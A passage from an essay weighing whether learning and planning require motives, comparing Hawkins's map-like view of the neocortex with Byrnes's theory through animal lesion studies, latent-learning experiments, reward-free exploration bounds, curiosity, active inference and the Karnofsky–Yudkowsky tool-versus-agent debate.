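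- It *stores* a motive if it has learned from rewards what is worth getting or avoiding, and keeps a record.
- It *carries out* a motive if it helps to turn that motive into action.

Hawkins's comparison of the cortex to a map suggests that the cortex does none of these. On Byrnes's theory the cortex originates no values, but the learning subsystem as a whole certainly stores them, because it includes the Thought Assessors. He expects to find most of the Thought Assessors in the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, so the cortex itself might contain few values. Studies of what animals can want without a cortex, and recordings from the cortex, could help test this.

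### Animals and children without a cortex

Animals without a cortex still have plenty of appetites, which suggests that the cortex doesn't originate the basic motives. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker reviewed the evidence as part of a larger argument about consciousness (Merker 2007, *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*). Once they have recovered from the operation, rats without a cortex eat, swim, groom, play, climb and defend themselves. A casual observer wouldn't notice anything wrong with them. Females that lose the cortex soon after birth can raise pups to maturity, though less well than other mothers.

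Whishaw (1985) describes male rats that can copulate without a cortex, though researchers once suspected that males needed it because their part in mating is more complicated than the female's. Grooming doesn't depend on the cortex either, but nest building seems to. A rat that builds no nest after losing its cortex might not want one, or it might want one but be unable to put the steps together. Removing the cortex therefore doesn't show by itself whether the cortex produces the motive or helps the rat act on it.

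The result is much the same in cats. One team removed the cortex on both sides in newborn kittens and watched them into adulthood. The cats ate, drank and groomed adequately, the females mated and looked after their young, and all of them used sight and touch to get around. The team also trained two of the cats to choose between visual patterns in a T-shaped maze.

These experiments are good evidence that hunger, sex, play and self-defence begin below the cortex. They are also evidence that the cortex is not the only part of the brain that models the world. The cats learned a visual task without a cortex, and Merker cites several learning tests on which rats without one did as well as intact rats. These animals learned using parts of the brain that Hawkins calls "old".

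Electrical stimulation experiments support the lesion evidence. Stimulating sites in the midbrain and the region just above it, which includes the hypothalamus, often produces whole, natural-looking behaviour, such as exploring, feeding or defence. Stimulation higher or lower in the brain tends to produce only fragments of behaviour. Merker infers that systems throughout the brain place bids with the upper brainstem for where to look and what to do next, and that the cortex is one prominent bidder. If so, the cortex does more than map the world, because a bid is a recommendation.

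The human evidence is more striking but less secure. In hydranencephaly, most of the cortex is missing, for example after a stroke in the womb, and fluid fills the space inside a normally shaped skull. Doctors routinely classify these children as vegetative. Merker joined an online group for their parents and carers, read more than 26,000 of its messages and kept about 1,200 that described informative behaviour. In October 2004 he also spent a week with five of the families, whose affected children were between ten months and five years old, and recorded four hours of video.

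He found that they smiled and laughed, preferred particular toys, tunes and people, and fussed and arched their backs when something displeased them. Some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise, or pressed switches that started a favourite toy, and showed pleasure when it worked. Shewmon and colleagues had earlier examined four such children in good conditions and concluded that all four were conscious.

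Parents may see more in a smile than is there, and Merker already had a theory that predicted what he saw in the children. Most of them also have some cortex left, which might explain their responses. Merker replies persuasively that the remnants are often in the visual areas and rarely in the auditory ones, yet the children generally hear better than they see. If the remnants were responsible, the children should see better than they hear. He also cites a girl, described by the neurologist Gamper in 1926, who smiled although a post-mortem examination found no brain tissue above the thalamus, and even the thalamus had not worked. At the least, preferring one tune to another doesn't seem to need much cortex.

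All of these cases remove the model and leave the motives, while Hawkins needs the reverse, a working cortex without motives. Surgeons can't produce one, because the cortex needs groups of cells in the brainstem to keep it active. Moruzzi and Magoun discovered this in the 1940s, and damage to those cells can leave an animal in a coma. Researchers couldn't learn from an inactive cortex whether a working one has desires.

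The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper treated epilepsy by removing large pieces of cortex from patients who were awake and talking, and in 1954 they summarized 750 operations. According to Merker, they concluded that the removals deprived patients of particular kinds of information or ability, but never of consciousness. This fits the view that the cortex supplies knowledge to something else. But Penfield and Jasper were studying consciousness, and a patient who can talk through an operation may still have lost some interest in things.

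### Knowing where the food is and not going for it

Removing a chemical while leaving the tissue intact is a more precise way to separate knowledge from motive. In 2005 Robinson and colleagues tested mice genetically unable to make dopamine. These mice hardly move and will starve next to food. An injection of L-dopa, which the body converts into dopamine, restores movement and feeding for some hours.

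Robinson and colleagues trained the mice in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. Mice without dopamine did very little, so the experimenters gave some of them caffeine, which got them moving. These mice still didn't reliably seek the food, but when they later received L-dopa, they behaved like animals that had already learned where the food was. Robinson and colleagues concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards, but not to learn about them or like them.

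Of all the animal experiments, this one comes closest to supporting Hawkins's view of the neocortex as a map. The mice had knowledge they didn't use until they had dopamine, a chemical from the midbrain. This supports a separation between knowing about a reward and going after it, and it gives dopamine a role in turning a stored motive into action. But the mice weren't without motives, since by Robinson and colleagues' own account they still liked the food, and the experiment doesn't show that their knowledge was in the cortex.

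### Rewards in the cortex's own maps

Two experiments from 2019 found that the cortex's maps change depending on where food is, which shouldn't happen if the cortex stored no values. Both teams recorded from the entorhinal cortex of rats, where each grid cell fires at regularly spaced places that form a lattice across the floor.

Boccara and colleagues had rats learn three new food locations every day on a board full of small wells. As the rats learned, many of the places where the grid cells fired moved towards the food, and the distortion lasted. Butler and colleagues compared rats foraging for scattered food with the same rats returning to a remembered spot for a reward. The map changed to include the rewarded spot, and the experimenters could then work out the rat's position near that spot more accurately from the firing of its cells.

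These results are awkward for Hawkins, because he thinks that cortical columns evolved from the mapping machinery of the entorhinal cortex. If reward changes the maps there, it may change the maps in the columns too. But desires can shape a map that has none of its own, as when a street atlas prints the city centre at a larger scale because its readers want to go there. Both experiments show that reward shapes what the map records, though they leave open whether the rat's cortex also values the rewarded place or only represents it in more detail.

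Shuler and Bear found an effect of reward in the primary visual cortex. This was more surprising, because it is the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes and so the part most expected to simply record what is there. In their experiment, published in 2006, rats wore goggles that flashed a light into one eye or the other. A thirsty rat then got water after licking a tube a certain number of times, which depended on which eye had seen the flash. The cells at first responded only to the light, but after training the activity of many of them marked when the water was due.

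This can be read as just more knowledge. Water follows a flash after a certain delay, and a perfect map of the rat's world would include that fact. Preferring water to no water would be something more, and timing alone can't reveal it. Still, the visual cortex had learned about something it couldn't see, which suggests that information about rewards reaches even this part of the cortex and changes what it learns.

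In 2025, the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between neuroscience groups, published recordings from more than 600,000 neurons in 139 mice, covering 279 regions of the brain. Each mouse turned a small wheel to move a striped patch to the middle of a screen, and got water if it turned the wheel the right way. Signals about the patch appeared in a limited set of regions, but signals about the mouse's movements and the reward appeared nearly all over the brain, including much of the cortex.

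These recordings show that the working cortex is not isolated from value, but they are weaker evidence about motives than their scale suggests. A mouse that gets water also licks, so some of the activity that follows a reward may reflect the licking. A signal present in 200 regions could also have started in one of them.

### Losing the will to act, and feeling it return

Damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies on the inner surface of each hemisphere towards the front, seems to take motivation away. People with severe damage there may lie awake, follow others with their eyes, and hardly speak or move, a condition called akinetic mutism. Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who developed it after a stroke and later recovered. She remembered that she'd had nothing to say during that time, and that she hadn't felt trapped or unable to talk.

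Her case is nearly the reverse of that of the children with hydranencephaly, who still show wants despite lacking most of the cortex. She had most of her cortex and seemed to want nothing. If the cortex were only a map, losing a piece of it should take away some knowledge, such as how to recognise faces, but not the wish to speak. Strokes in this area often damage neighbouring regions that help to start movements, so it's hard to know exactly which damage caused which symptom, but her own report doesn't sound like a problem with movement.

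Parvizi and colleagues produced something like the opposite effect in 2013. Two patients with epilepsy had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could find the source of their seizures. When the team passed a small current through electrodes in the middle part of the cingulate cortex, the patients' hearts beat faster, and both felt that a challenge was approaching and that they were determined to get through it. One compared it to driving into a storm. The patients reported no such feelings when the team only pretended to switch on the current or applied it a few millimetres away.

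The patients felt determined without having anything particular to be determined about, as if the current had started the process that sustains effort without supplying a goal. Two patients are very few, but the result is specific and hard to explain if the cortex holds only knowledge. It is consistent with the cortex carrying out motives.

These findings don't show that determination begins in the cingulate cortex. Merker describes heavy connections from this region to the midbrain and to the zona incerta, a small area beneath the thalamus that he thinks helps select the next action, and a current in the cingulate cortex may well travel along them. The evidence from patients with damage is equally ambiguous, because the damage could have cut a pathway that determination depends on without destroying its source.

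### Origins and copies

The two sets of evidence conflict less than they appear to. Lesions show that the basic motives begin mostly below the cortex. The recordings and the cingulate cases come from animals and people who had been learning from rewards for months or years. By then the cortex contains a lot of information about what is worth having, and at least one region of it helps sustain effort. These findings are compatible with Byrnes's division but not with Hawkins's comparison of the cortex to a map.

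These studies give no reason to expect that an engineer who copied only the cortex's way of learning would also copy hunger or fear. But copying the cortex of an adult rat, with every connection at its learned strength, would also copy what the rat had learned to seek and avoid. Hawkins wants to copy the way of learning, so the recordings don't refute his plan. They do mean that the machine's model could acquire values as soon as anyone trained it with rewards, and that removing the source of the rewards later might not remove those values.

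The lesions also don't show that *every* motive starts below the cortex. The motives that survive in these animals are the ones a rat obviously needs, and a rat can't report whether it has lost a less obvious one, such as an interest in things. Curiosity is the most likely exception. The cortex constantly detects errors in its predictions, and if something made those errors attractive, the result would be a motive that depended on the cortex's own activity. Byrnes thinks the cortex would supply the information about errors and the brainstem would turn it into a reward, though he admits that it is a little arbitrary to assign a connection between the two to one side or the other. Rats without a cortex still explore, so at least part of the urge to explore comes from below it.

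## Whether learning about the world requires a motive

In 1930 the Berkeley psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment on what hungry rats learn about a maze with no food in it. At the time, many psychologists believed that animals learn through reinforcement, in which a reward such as food makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. On that view, a creature without desires could not learn, because nothing could reward it. Hawkins's map argument depends on such a creature being able to learn.

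### Ten days without food

Tolman and Honzik counted the wrong turns rats made in a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions with dead ends along the way. Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, describes three groups of rats. The first group found food at the end of the maze every day, the second never did, and the third found food only from the eleventh day on. If rats learned only through reinforcement, the third group should have improved from day 11 about as slowly as the first group had at the beginning. Instead, its errors fell to the first group's level and then below it.

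Tolman concluded that these rats had been learning the layout all along and had lacked only a reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning. In his view, an animal can acquire knowledge without reward, and reward affects what it does with that knowledge. In the notation of states and rewards, the rats spent ten days learning T, and on the eleventh the experimenters changed R.

A later experiment suggested that rats learn a layout as well as a sequence of turns. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish blocked an alley that had led to food and opened 18 others. A rat that had only learned to run down the old alley should have picked one right beside it. Few did, and the rats most often chose an alley that pointed towards where the food had been.

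The Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ* cites Tolman's rats as evidence that mammals learn models of the world without reward signals. This is a fair use of the experiment, but people often claim that it shows more. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and counted it as an error to say that latent learning proves "unequivocally" that learning needs no reinforcement.

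One reason for caution is that the rats that never found food also made somewhat fewer errors as the days went by, so something about the end of the maze may have mattered to them. *Tell me why*, a paper on episodic memory, suggests that getting out of the maze was a small reward in itself. The rats were also hungry, which gave them a reason to explore a strange place, and they may also have been curious.

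None of Tolman's groups of rats was free of motives, and it's hard to see how one could have been, since a rat with no motives would presumably not have moved. The closest case is the mice without dopamine, which hardly moved until they were given caffeine, and then learned where the food was but didn't reliably go to get it. A motive might matter for learning because it gets the animal moving, or because it provides the reward from which the animal learns. Tolman's result is good evidence that rats can learn without a food reward, but it doesn't show whether they would have learned anything if they'd had no reason to walk.

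### Where the rats had walked

Even when an animal learns a map without reward, its route affects what the map contains. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment by Karn and Munn in which two groups of rats explored an empty maze for the same amount of time. The experimenters ended a trial for one group when the rat reached the place where food would later be, and removed rats in the other group from wherever they happened to be. Both groups later learned to find the food faster than rats that had never explored the maze, but the first group learned fastest.

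Sutherland and Linggard found something similar with rats that had to swim to a hidden platform. They first showed some rats the platform's correct location and others a wrong one. The rats shown the wrong location were slower at first than rats that had never seen the pool, presumably because they were looking in the wrong place. But once they found the right location, they soon did better than the newcomers.

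Menezes and colleagues explain these results with a kind of map called the successor representation. Instead of recording where each action leads, it records how often the animal can expect to visit each place later on:

M(s, s′, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ₊₁ = s′)]

The sum starts from state s and action a. The term 1(…) equals 1 when the animal is at s′ and 0 otherwise, and γ discounts later visits. The animal multiplies each entry by the reward at that place and adds the results to get the value of an action.

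Suppose a passage leads to a fork with a room on either side, and γ is 0.9. A rat that has turned right half the time stores 0.45 for the right-hand room. A rat that has turned right one time in ten stores 0.09. If the experimenter now puts food worth 5 in that room, the first rat values entering the passage at 2.25 and the second at 0.45. The maze and T are the same for both rats, but the second undervalues the passage because of its habits.

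In simulations, Menezes and colleagues gave an artificial learner 50 trials without reward and then 50 with it. Exploration that ended at the future reward site helped more than random exploration, as it had with the rats. Some of this advantage may have come from having the learner replay staying at the end point, which was meant to imitate the time real rats spend shut in the goal box. The simulation is still a useful model of how a map can contain no rewards and yet depend heavily on what the learner was doing. In Karn and Munn's experiment, the experimenters already knew where the food would go when they decided where each trial should end, so the rats' maps were better partly because of what the experimenters wanted.

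### The kitten in the gondola

Hawkins holds that brains learn by moving. In support, Leadholm and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs inside a striped drum for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness, connected by a bar to a small gondola that carried the other, so the second kitten moved whenever the first did. Both saw much the same stripes.

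The walking kittens soon learned to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and they stayed off the side of a glass table that seemed to have a deep drop beneath it. The kittens from the gondola did neither reliably, but they caught up after a couple of days of running freely in the light.

Held and Hein took away the gondola kitten's control over what it saw, but they didn't remove any motives. The kitten could be as hungry, playful or curious as its partner, so the result doesn't show that learning requires an active, motivated creature, although people sometimes read it that way. The tests that the passive kittens failed also measured how they used vision to guide movement, so they may have learned a good deal about the drum that nobody tested.

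A machine can produce its own movements without preferring any of them. A robot arm could send random commands to its joints, track where its hand goes, and learn which commands put the hand where. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, mention a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room "from random wandering". The example is especially helpful because they think that acting is central to intelligence.

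But random movement works only when the interesting things are easy to find by chance. The Thousand Brains Project points out that someone who moved at random near a bicycle might take thousands of years to discover how to ride it. A machine could explore a living room by moving at random, but it couldn't learn most of what an intelligent machine would need to know that way.

### Preparing for a goal that nobody has chosen yet

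Computer scientists have studied how a learner could explore more efficiently than this without knowing how its knowledge will be used. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Chi Jin and colleagues split the work into two phases. The learner first explores and collects data without a reward function. Then someone supplies one, and the learner has to plan for it using only that data.

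Suppose the world has S states and A actions, and that each episode of exploration lasts H steps. Jin and colleagues prove that, after enough episodes, the learner will with high probability be able to find a policy within ε of the best possible one for *any* reward function, and for as many of them as anyone cares to supply. Leaving out logarithms and lower-order terms, the number of episodes that suffices is about

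S²A · H⁵ / ε²

They also prove that any method needs at least about S²AH²/ε² episodes in the worst case, so the S² is unavoidable. When the learner is given its reward from the start, the number of episodes grows with S instead. In a building with 100 rooms and four possible moves, S²A is 40,000 and SA is 400, so preparing for every goal takes roughly 100 times as many episodes as preparing for one. Halving ε multiplies the number of episodes by four.

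This is about as close as mathematics comes to Hawkins's picture of a model that is useful for any purpose and committed to none. But the "reward-free" exploration algorithm in the proof does use rewards, which it assigns itself. For each room and time step, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that room at that moment and 0 for everything else, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find policies for getting there. It gathers its data by following a mixture of all these policies.

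So the learner spends the first phase pursuing one invented reward after another. In the broad sense of "motive", each of these is a motive while it lasts, though the learner drops it afterwards and favours no room overall. A defender of Hawkins could reasonably say that motives this brief and evenly spread are nothing to worry about. The amount of exploration required is a bigger difficulty. With a million states, S² is a trillion, and the real world has far more than a million states. Methods that exploit regularities in the world can do much better than this worst case, but no learner can study everything equally closely, so something has to determine what it attends to.

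### Ten thousand visits and four

What happens if the decision is left to a desire for food? Suppose a box at the end of a corridor contains food with probability 0.5, and a learner estimates that probability by counting. The typical error of its estimate after n visits is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 0.5 / √n

The typical error is 0.005 after 10,000 visits and 0.25 after 4. A learner that has made 10,000 trips down its favourite corridor and 4 down another therefore knows the first extremely well and almost nothing about the second. If it had divided the same trips equally, its typical error would have been about 0.007 for both corridors, which is slightly worse for the first and much better for the second.

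The neglect can also last. Suppose the second corridor is better, with food 60 per cent of the time. A learner that visits it four times still has an 18 per cent chance of finding food at most once. If the learner cares only about food, it will then go back to the first corridor and stay there, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

Motives don't always make a map worse. A learner with no preferences might have stood at the junction and learned nothing about either corridor. But a strong desire for one thing is a poor guide to the world at large, so a machine meant to understand the whole world would need another way to choose where to look.

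### Curiosity as a score

The obvious candidate is curiosity, and it is the hardest case for the map argument. A learner that chooses its own observations has to rank them somehow. One way is by information gain, which measures how much an observation should reduce the learner's uncertainty. If h stands for the possible hypotheses and o for what the learner might observe after action a, then

IG(a) = H[p(h)] − Eₒ[H[p(h | o, a)]]

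Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 when the learner is sure and 1 bit when two hypotheses are equally likely. The formula is the learner's current uncertainty minus the uncertainty the learner expects to have after looking.

If a cupboard is either always full or always empty, with even odds, looking inside it once gains 1 bit of information, and looking again gains nothing. Reading a label on the door that is right 90 per cent of the time, instead of looking inside, would gain about 0.53 bits. A learner that already knows a coin is fair can't predict the result of a toss, but seeing the result teaches it nothing about the coin, so the information gain is zero. Some artificial learners are built to seek out whatever they predict badly, and a learner like that could watch coin tosses forever.

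Curiosity is also different from the learning rule. In self-supervised learning, a prediction error changes the model whatever the data are, while a motive affects which data to seek. Byrnes stresses this difference when people suggest that the brain simply "wants" to reduce its prediction errors. A person with only that wish could satisfy it by sitting all day in a dark room where nothing surprising happens, and hardly anyone wants to do that.

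A preference for information is a motive on the broad definition, as is Monty's rule for choosing its views. It is much milder than hunger, because a learner who looks in a cupboard doesn't mind whether it is full or empty. But it can still cause damage, as when a child takes a clock apart just to see how it works.

Byrnes puts the curiosity drive in the steering subsystem, along with hunger and fear. He thinks a general intelligence probably needs curiosity but doesn't need social instincts, which people merely happen to have. His evidence that social instincts are unnecessary is that they vary enormously between people, and that some high-functioning sociopaths understand the world well and can carry out elaborate plans. If he's right, an engineer could build an intelligent machine without guilt or the wish for status, but the machine would still need some drives, probably including curiosity.

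Byrnes also thinks that curiosity matters most at the beginning. A machine that already knows a lot and is trying to invent a better solar cell will look for new information because it has learned that doing so is useful, so it no longer needs to enjoy it. A machine that knows nothing hasn't learned this yet. Its makers could therefore build in a curiosity drive for early training and perhaps turn it off later. The finished machine would then have no innate drive, as Hawkins wants, but it would have needed one during training, and in Byrnes's example it would still have the goal of inventing a better solar cell.

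Curiosity alone may not be enough either. Byrnes worries that a purely curious machine would have no direction, and might spend eternity finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. There is evidence that the brainstem gives human newborns some direction by drawing their attention to faces and the sound of speech, and Byrnes expects that an artificial intelligence would need something similar, at least early on. So a learner may have to rank observations using some view of which parts of the world are worth knowing, which information gain doesn't supply.

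### Active inference

Some neuroscientists deny that wanting and predicting are separate in the first place. In active inference, a theory that Karl Friston developed, an animal chooses actions by a single quantity called expected free energy. One common way of writing it for a policy π is

G(π) = −(expected information gain) − E[ln p(o | C)]

The animal chooses the policy with the lowest G. The unfamiliar term, p(o | C), represents preferences as probabilities. An animal that likes being warm "expects" to be warm and acts to make that expectation come true, much as Chen's comedian makes his fall match his idea of it. If the theory is right to treat desires as a kind of prediction, a machine that only predicts might already have part of what it needs to have desires.

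An example shows how the two terms behave. An agent can open one of three boxes. It knows that the first always contains a sweet and that the second contains a sweet half the time, at random. The third either always contains a sweet or never does, and the agent does not know which. The table gives G, calculated with natural logarithms, for each box as the agent's preference for finding a sweet rises from 0.5 (indifference) to 0.95.

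| Box | Preference 0.5 | Preference 0.75 | Preference 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a sweet | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| A sweet half the time, at random | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.52 |
| Always or never, unknown which | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.83 |

With no preference, the agent opens the third box because that is the only one it can learn from. It still does so with a mild preference, but with a strong preference it takes the certain sweet. The second and third boxes offer the same chance of a sweet, so the difference between them comes entirely from information. That difference stays at about 0.69 in every column, so the value of information doesn't depend on what the agent wants.

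In this form, expected free energy is the sum of two separable terms, one for preferences and one for curiosity, so an engineer can make the preferences flat and keep the curiosity. The theory does measure knowledge and sweets in the same units, which implies that animals trade one against the other at some rate. That is a substantive claim about animals, but it doesn't show that a predictor must have preferences.

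Writing preferences as probabilities doesn't turn them into beliefs. If an agent expects a sweet and finds an empty box, it could lower p(o | C), the probability that encodes its preference for a sweet, and after enough failures it would be content with an empty box. Agents in these models normally keep their preferences and try another box, so by the test of direction of fit, C is a desire.

The Thousand Brains Project calls this family of theories "broadly compatible" with its own, because both treat the neocortex as a system that predicts the world. But it finds them too broad to use for building practical machines. The project's own machine still has to choose what to look at, and someone on its forum asked what makes it do so.

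### Whether Monty needs a motivation

In *Does Monty Need a Motivation to Drive Model Learning?*, a post on the project's forum, xiaowenhao pointed out that in Hawkins's theory the old brain supplies the motivation, and asked whether Monty would need an equivalent to guide its learning. They also asked whether building the model was itself the motivation, and whether Monty stopped moving once its model matched the data.

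Leadholm, who works on Monty, answered that this was broadly correct. Monty moves to recognise objects or build models of them, and an experiment typically ends once it has recognised the object. Each learning module therefore has a simple internal "motivation" (his quotation marks) to learn about objects and infer what they are. He added that this is arguably a module's default without any outside drive: it tries to predict what it is seeing, and learns if it doesn't understand. He expects something like this to remain in future versions.

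This goes further than Hawkins's comparison with a map allows, because a map has no default behaviour without an outside drive. Leadholm places the more substantial goals outside the modules, as Hawkins would. In the brain they probably come from structures such as the hypothalamus, and in Monty a human programmer might set them. But the default behaviour stays in the modules, the counterparts of cortical columns, and the programmer doesn't have to request it each time.

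One could object that "motivation" is only a figure of speech here, since it refers to built-in movement policies, and a lawn sprinkler also moves systematically. That seems right for the policy of scanning an object, but not for the rule that picks the most informative view, which is a modest kind of curiosity.

xiaowenhao suggested a different way to get the data. Give a robot arm a target position for its hand, let it try to reach the target with the model it has, and correct the model whenever the hand ends up somewhere unexpected. The arm would learn how its joints work without being curious about them, because each attempt to reach a target also tests the model. A goal given as input could thus do some of the work of a drive. The person choosing the targets would then have to choose varied ones, or the arm would end up like the learner with the favourite corridor.

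### The case that intelligence needs agency

Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher, make a broader argument in a 2025 paper, updated in 2026. They describe agency as a cluster of abilities that come in degrees, including representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, choosing, planning and learning from mistakes. When an agent acts on an expectation, the result may contradict it, so every action is also a small experiment. In their words, "Inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry." They think intelligence could only have evolved together with agency, since even the earliest agents had to solve problems to survive.

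This is plausible as a history of animal intelligence. Their main artificial example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and became stronger than programs that had learned from human games. AlphaZero is a good example of learning through action, but it fits poorly with the claim that learning a *model* requires agency. As the Thousand Brains Project notes, it relied on an explicit model of the board. Its programmers gave it the rules of the game, which are T in the notation of states and actions. By playing, it learned which positions and moves were good for winning. Tolman's rats did nearly the opposite, learning the layout first and only later finding out where anything good was.

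Minai (2025) takes a stronger position in *Bounded Alignment*, defining general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf. He argues that any such agent needs drives, including curiosity and self-preservation, to succeed in a hazardous and changing world. He also argues that a world model continually produces hypotheses and recommendations that depend on the agent's internal state, rather than being "a passive oracle" that is idle until a decision-maker consults it.

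Much of Minai's argument follows from its definition of intelligence. If intelligence means exploiting an environment on one's own behalf, then a system with no interests of its own can't be intelligent, however much it knows. The point about hazards doesn't depend on that definition, and it is surely true of a mouse, which has to find its own food while avoiding owls. But a program on a server doesn't have to keep itself running, because people supply the electricity. The argument shows why an animal that didn't care about surviving wouldn't get to learn much, but it doesn't show that caring about survival is part of how learning works.

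### Learning from what other people collected

The best evidence that a learner doesn't need motives comes from systems that never choose what they observe. Chai and Railton themselves mention programs that recognise objects in photographs, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. They write that people don't usually consider these systems agents, because the systems only predict and categorise. AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories over decades. It didn't pick the proteins, and no protein was better for it than any other. It still learned something about the world that biologists had found extremely hard to predict.

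In the first and largest stage of its training, which is self-supervised, a language model doesn't choose its data either. Unless Minai's definition excludes these systems in advance, they show that a learner can acquire a great deal of knowledge without ranking its own observations.

A system with no motives of its own can still learn most accurately about what matters to other people. A navigation system that learns journey times from drivers' phones will predict them well for a motorway at five on a Friday and badly for a forest track, because many drivers want to get home and few want to visit the forest. Written text has the same bias on a much larger scale, since people write about what matters to them. A company that chooses a model's training text plays roughly the same role as the brainstem, which directs a newborn's attention to faces and speech.

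A passive learner can also learn by reading about other people's experiments. If it sees only umbrellas and wet streets, it can't tell from those data whether closing the umbrellas would dry the streets. An active learner could close some and find out. But human writing is full of reports of what happened when people intervened, from clinical trials to recipe reviews.

A passive learner may even learn how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained artificial agents purely to imitate an expert that first ran experiments to find out what caused what, then used the results to pursue a goal. When the agents could later act for themselves, they were able to run their own experiments and discover causal links that had never appeared in their training data. They learned this strategy without running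 any experiments during training, although the expert they imitated had run experiments and had a goal.

This sort of borrowing works as long as someone has already made the relevant observations. Reading can't reveal the result of an experiment that nobody has run, unless the result follows from what people already know. Otherwise, someone has to decide which experiment to do next. A scientist could make that decision and give the results to a predictor that plays no part in the choice. A machine that chooses the experiments itself needs some way of preferring one to another.

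## Whether planning and hard thinking require a motive

A machine that has learned about the world from other people's data still has to work out things such as a route, a proof or the design of an experiment. This involves choosing both what to do and what to think about along the way. Choosing what to do fits fairly easily with Hawkins's argument, but choosing what to think about is harder to reconcile with it.

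### A corridor of four rooms

Suppose a corridor has four rooms, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. A traveller with a perfect map starts in room 2 and can move one room left or right at each step. Reaching room 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the trip, and each step multiplies the reward by γ = 0.9.

The planner works backwards from the reward. From room 3, one step to the right reaches it, so that step is worth 0.9. From room 2, going right leads to room 3, which makes it worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Going left first means coming back again, so the reward is four steps away and worth only 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The general rule is

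Q(s, a) = γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s′) + max Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. The sum runs over every state s′ that might follow, and the bracket adds the reward at s′ to the value of the best next action, a′. If the trip ends at s′, the bracket contains only the reward.

| Where the reward lies | Value of going left | Value of going right | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 4 | 0.66 | 0.81 | Go right |
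| Room 1 | 0.90 | 0.73 | Go left |
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 | None |

T is the same in all three rows. Moving the reward from room 4 to room 1 reverses the traveller's direction. Without a reward, the planner still has a perfect map and could choose moves at random, but it would have no plan.

So planning does need a goal, but the goal can be an input, like the destination that a driver gives the road system.

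### Google Maps and the search for an answer

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a machine with general intelligence could work like Google Maps (*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*). He was criticising the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expected advanced AI to be dangerous by default. Google Maps scores several routes by such things as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. It plans routes far better than Karnofsky can, but it doesn't want anyone to drive them, and it has no reason to trick a user who prefers another road.

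Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given some data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely effects and some alternatives. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can turn an agent into a tool by replacing the second. He thought this would probably be possible for a general intelligence, though he wasn't highly confident.

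He also called it a "category error" to say such a tool wants something. On the broad definition of a motive, that goes a little too far, because the tool favours high values of P while it calculates. But he is right that nothing in the two steps makes the tool care whether anyone takes its advice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, had earlier claimed that even a machine that only answered questions would need goals "in order to decide how to think". He argued that it would have to plan how to acquire knowledge and then choose one answer from an enormous number of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague and replied that ordinary software already finds good answers in tool mode.

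Later in 2012, Yudkowsky replied that the instruction to "calculate which action is best" hides most of the difficulty. There are too many routes for a route planner to check them all, so it uses rules of thumb to decide which roads to explore. Some problems have no good rule of thumb. For Rubik's Cube, researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A machine that did better would have to invent new methods.

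He also doubted that displaying the answer would be simple. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn and the user asks why, the full explanation may be a tree of billions of move sequences. To give an explanation people can follow, the machine must choose among possible explanations, so it needs a way to score those too.

None of this shows that a planner needs a standing goal. A program can solve a Rubik's Cube without any desire to solve it, just as a pocket calculator can add without any desire to add. But a search that can't cover every possibility needs something to direct it, and Byrnes has a more precise argument about what that is.

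### Choosing what to think next

Byrnes was once enthusiastic, for a month or two, about the idea of a tool trained only by self-supervised learning, in effect a neocortex without a reward channel. By 2021 he was much less enthusiastic, mainly because he had come to believe that people choose their thoughts much as they choose their actions. Someone stuck on a geometry problem could continue with the same approach, try a simpler case or think about lunch. Byrnes thinks the person settles on one of these thoughts partly because the brain expects it to be more rewarding than the others.

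He pictures the neocortex as a large collection of small predictive models. A model gains influence when its predictions come true or when it leads to reward, and loses influence when its predictions fail or when it leads to something bad. Self-supervised learning tests models only for accuracy.

Accuracy can't help the brain choose between hypotheses that make themselves true. If the hypothesis "I will move my arm" controls the arm's muscles, the arm moves and the prediction error is zero. The error would also be zero if "I will keep my arm still" controlled them.

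Strategies for thinking have the same form, so this may matter even for a machine that is never supposed to move anything. "When I'm stuck on a geometry problem, I will draw another line" comes true if the thinker adopts it, and so does "When I'm stuck on a geometry problem, I will give up." To learn which habit is better, the thinker has to register that one of them tends to lead to good results. Byrnes concluded that a system without rewards would struggle to learn how to break down a problem, brainstorm or abandon an approach that isn't working. He thought it could still handle questions whose answers come to mind immediately, and that the language model GPT-3 worked this way.

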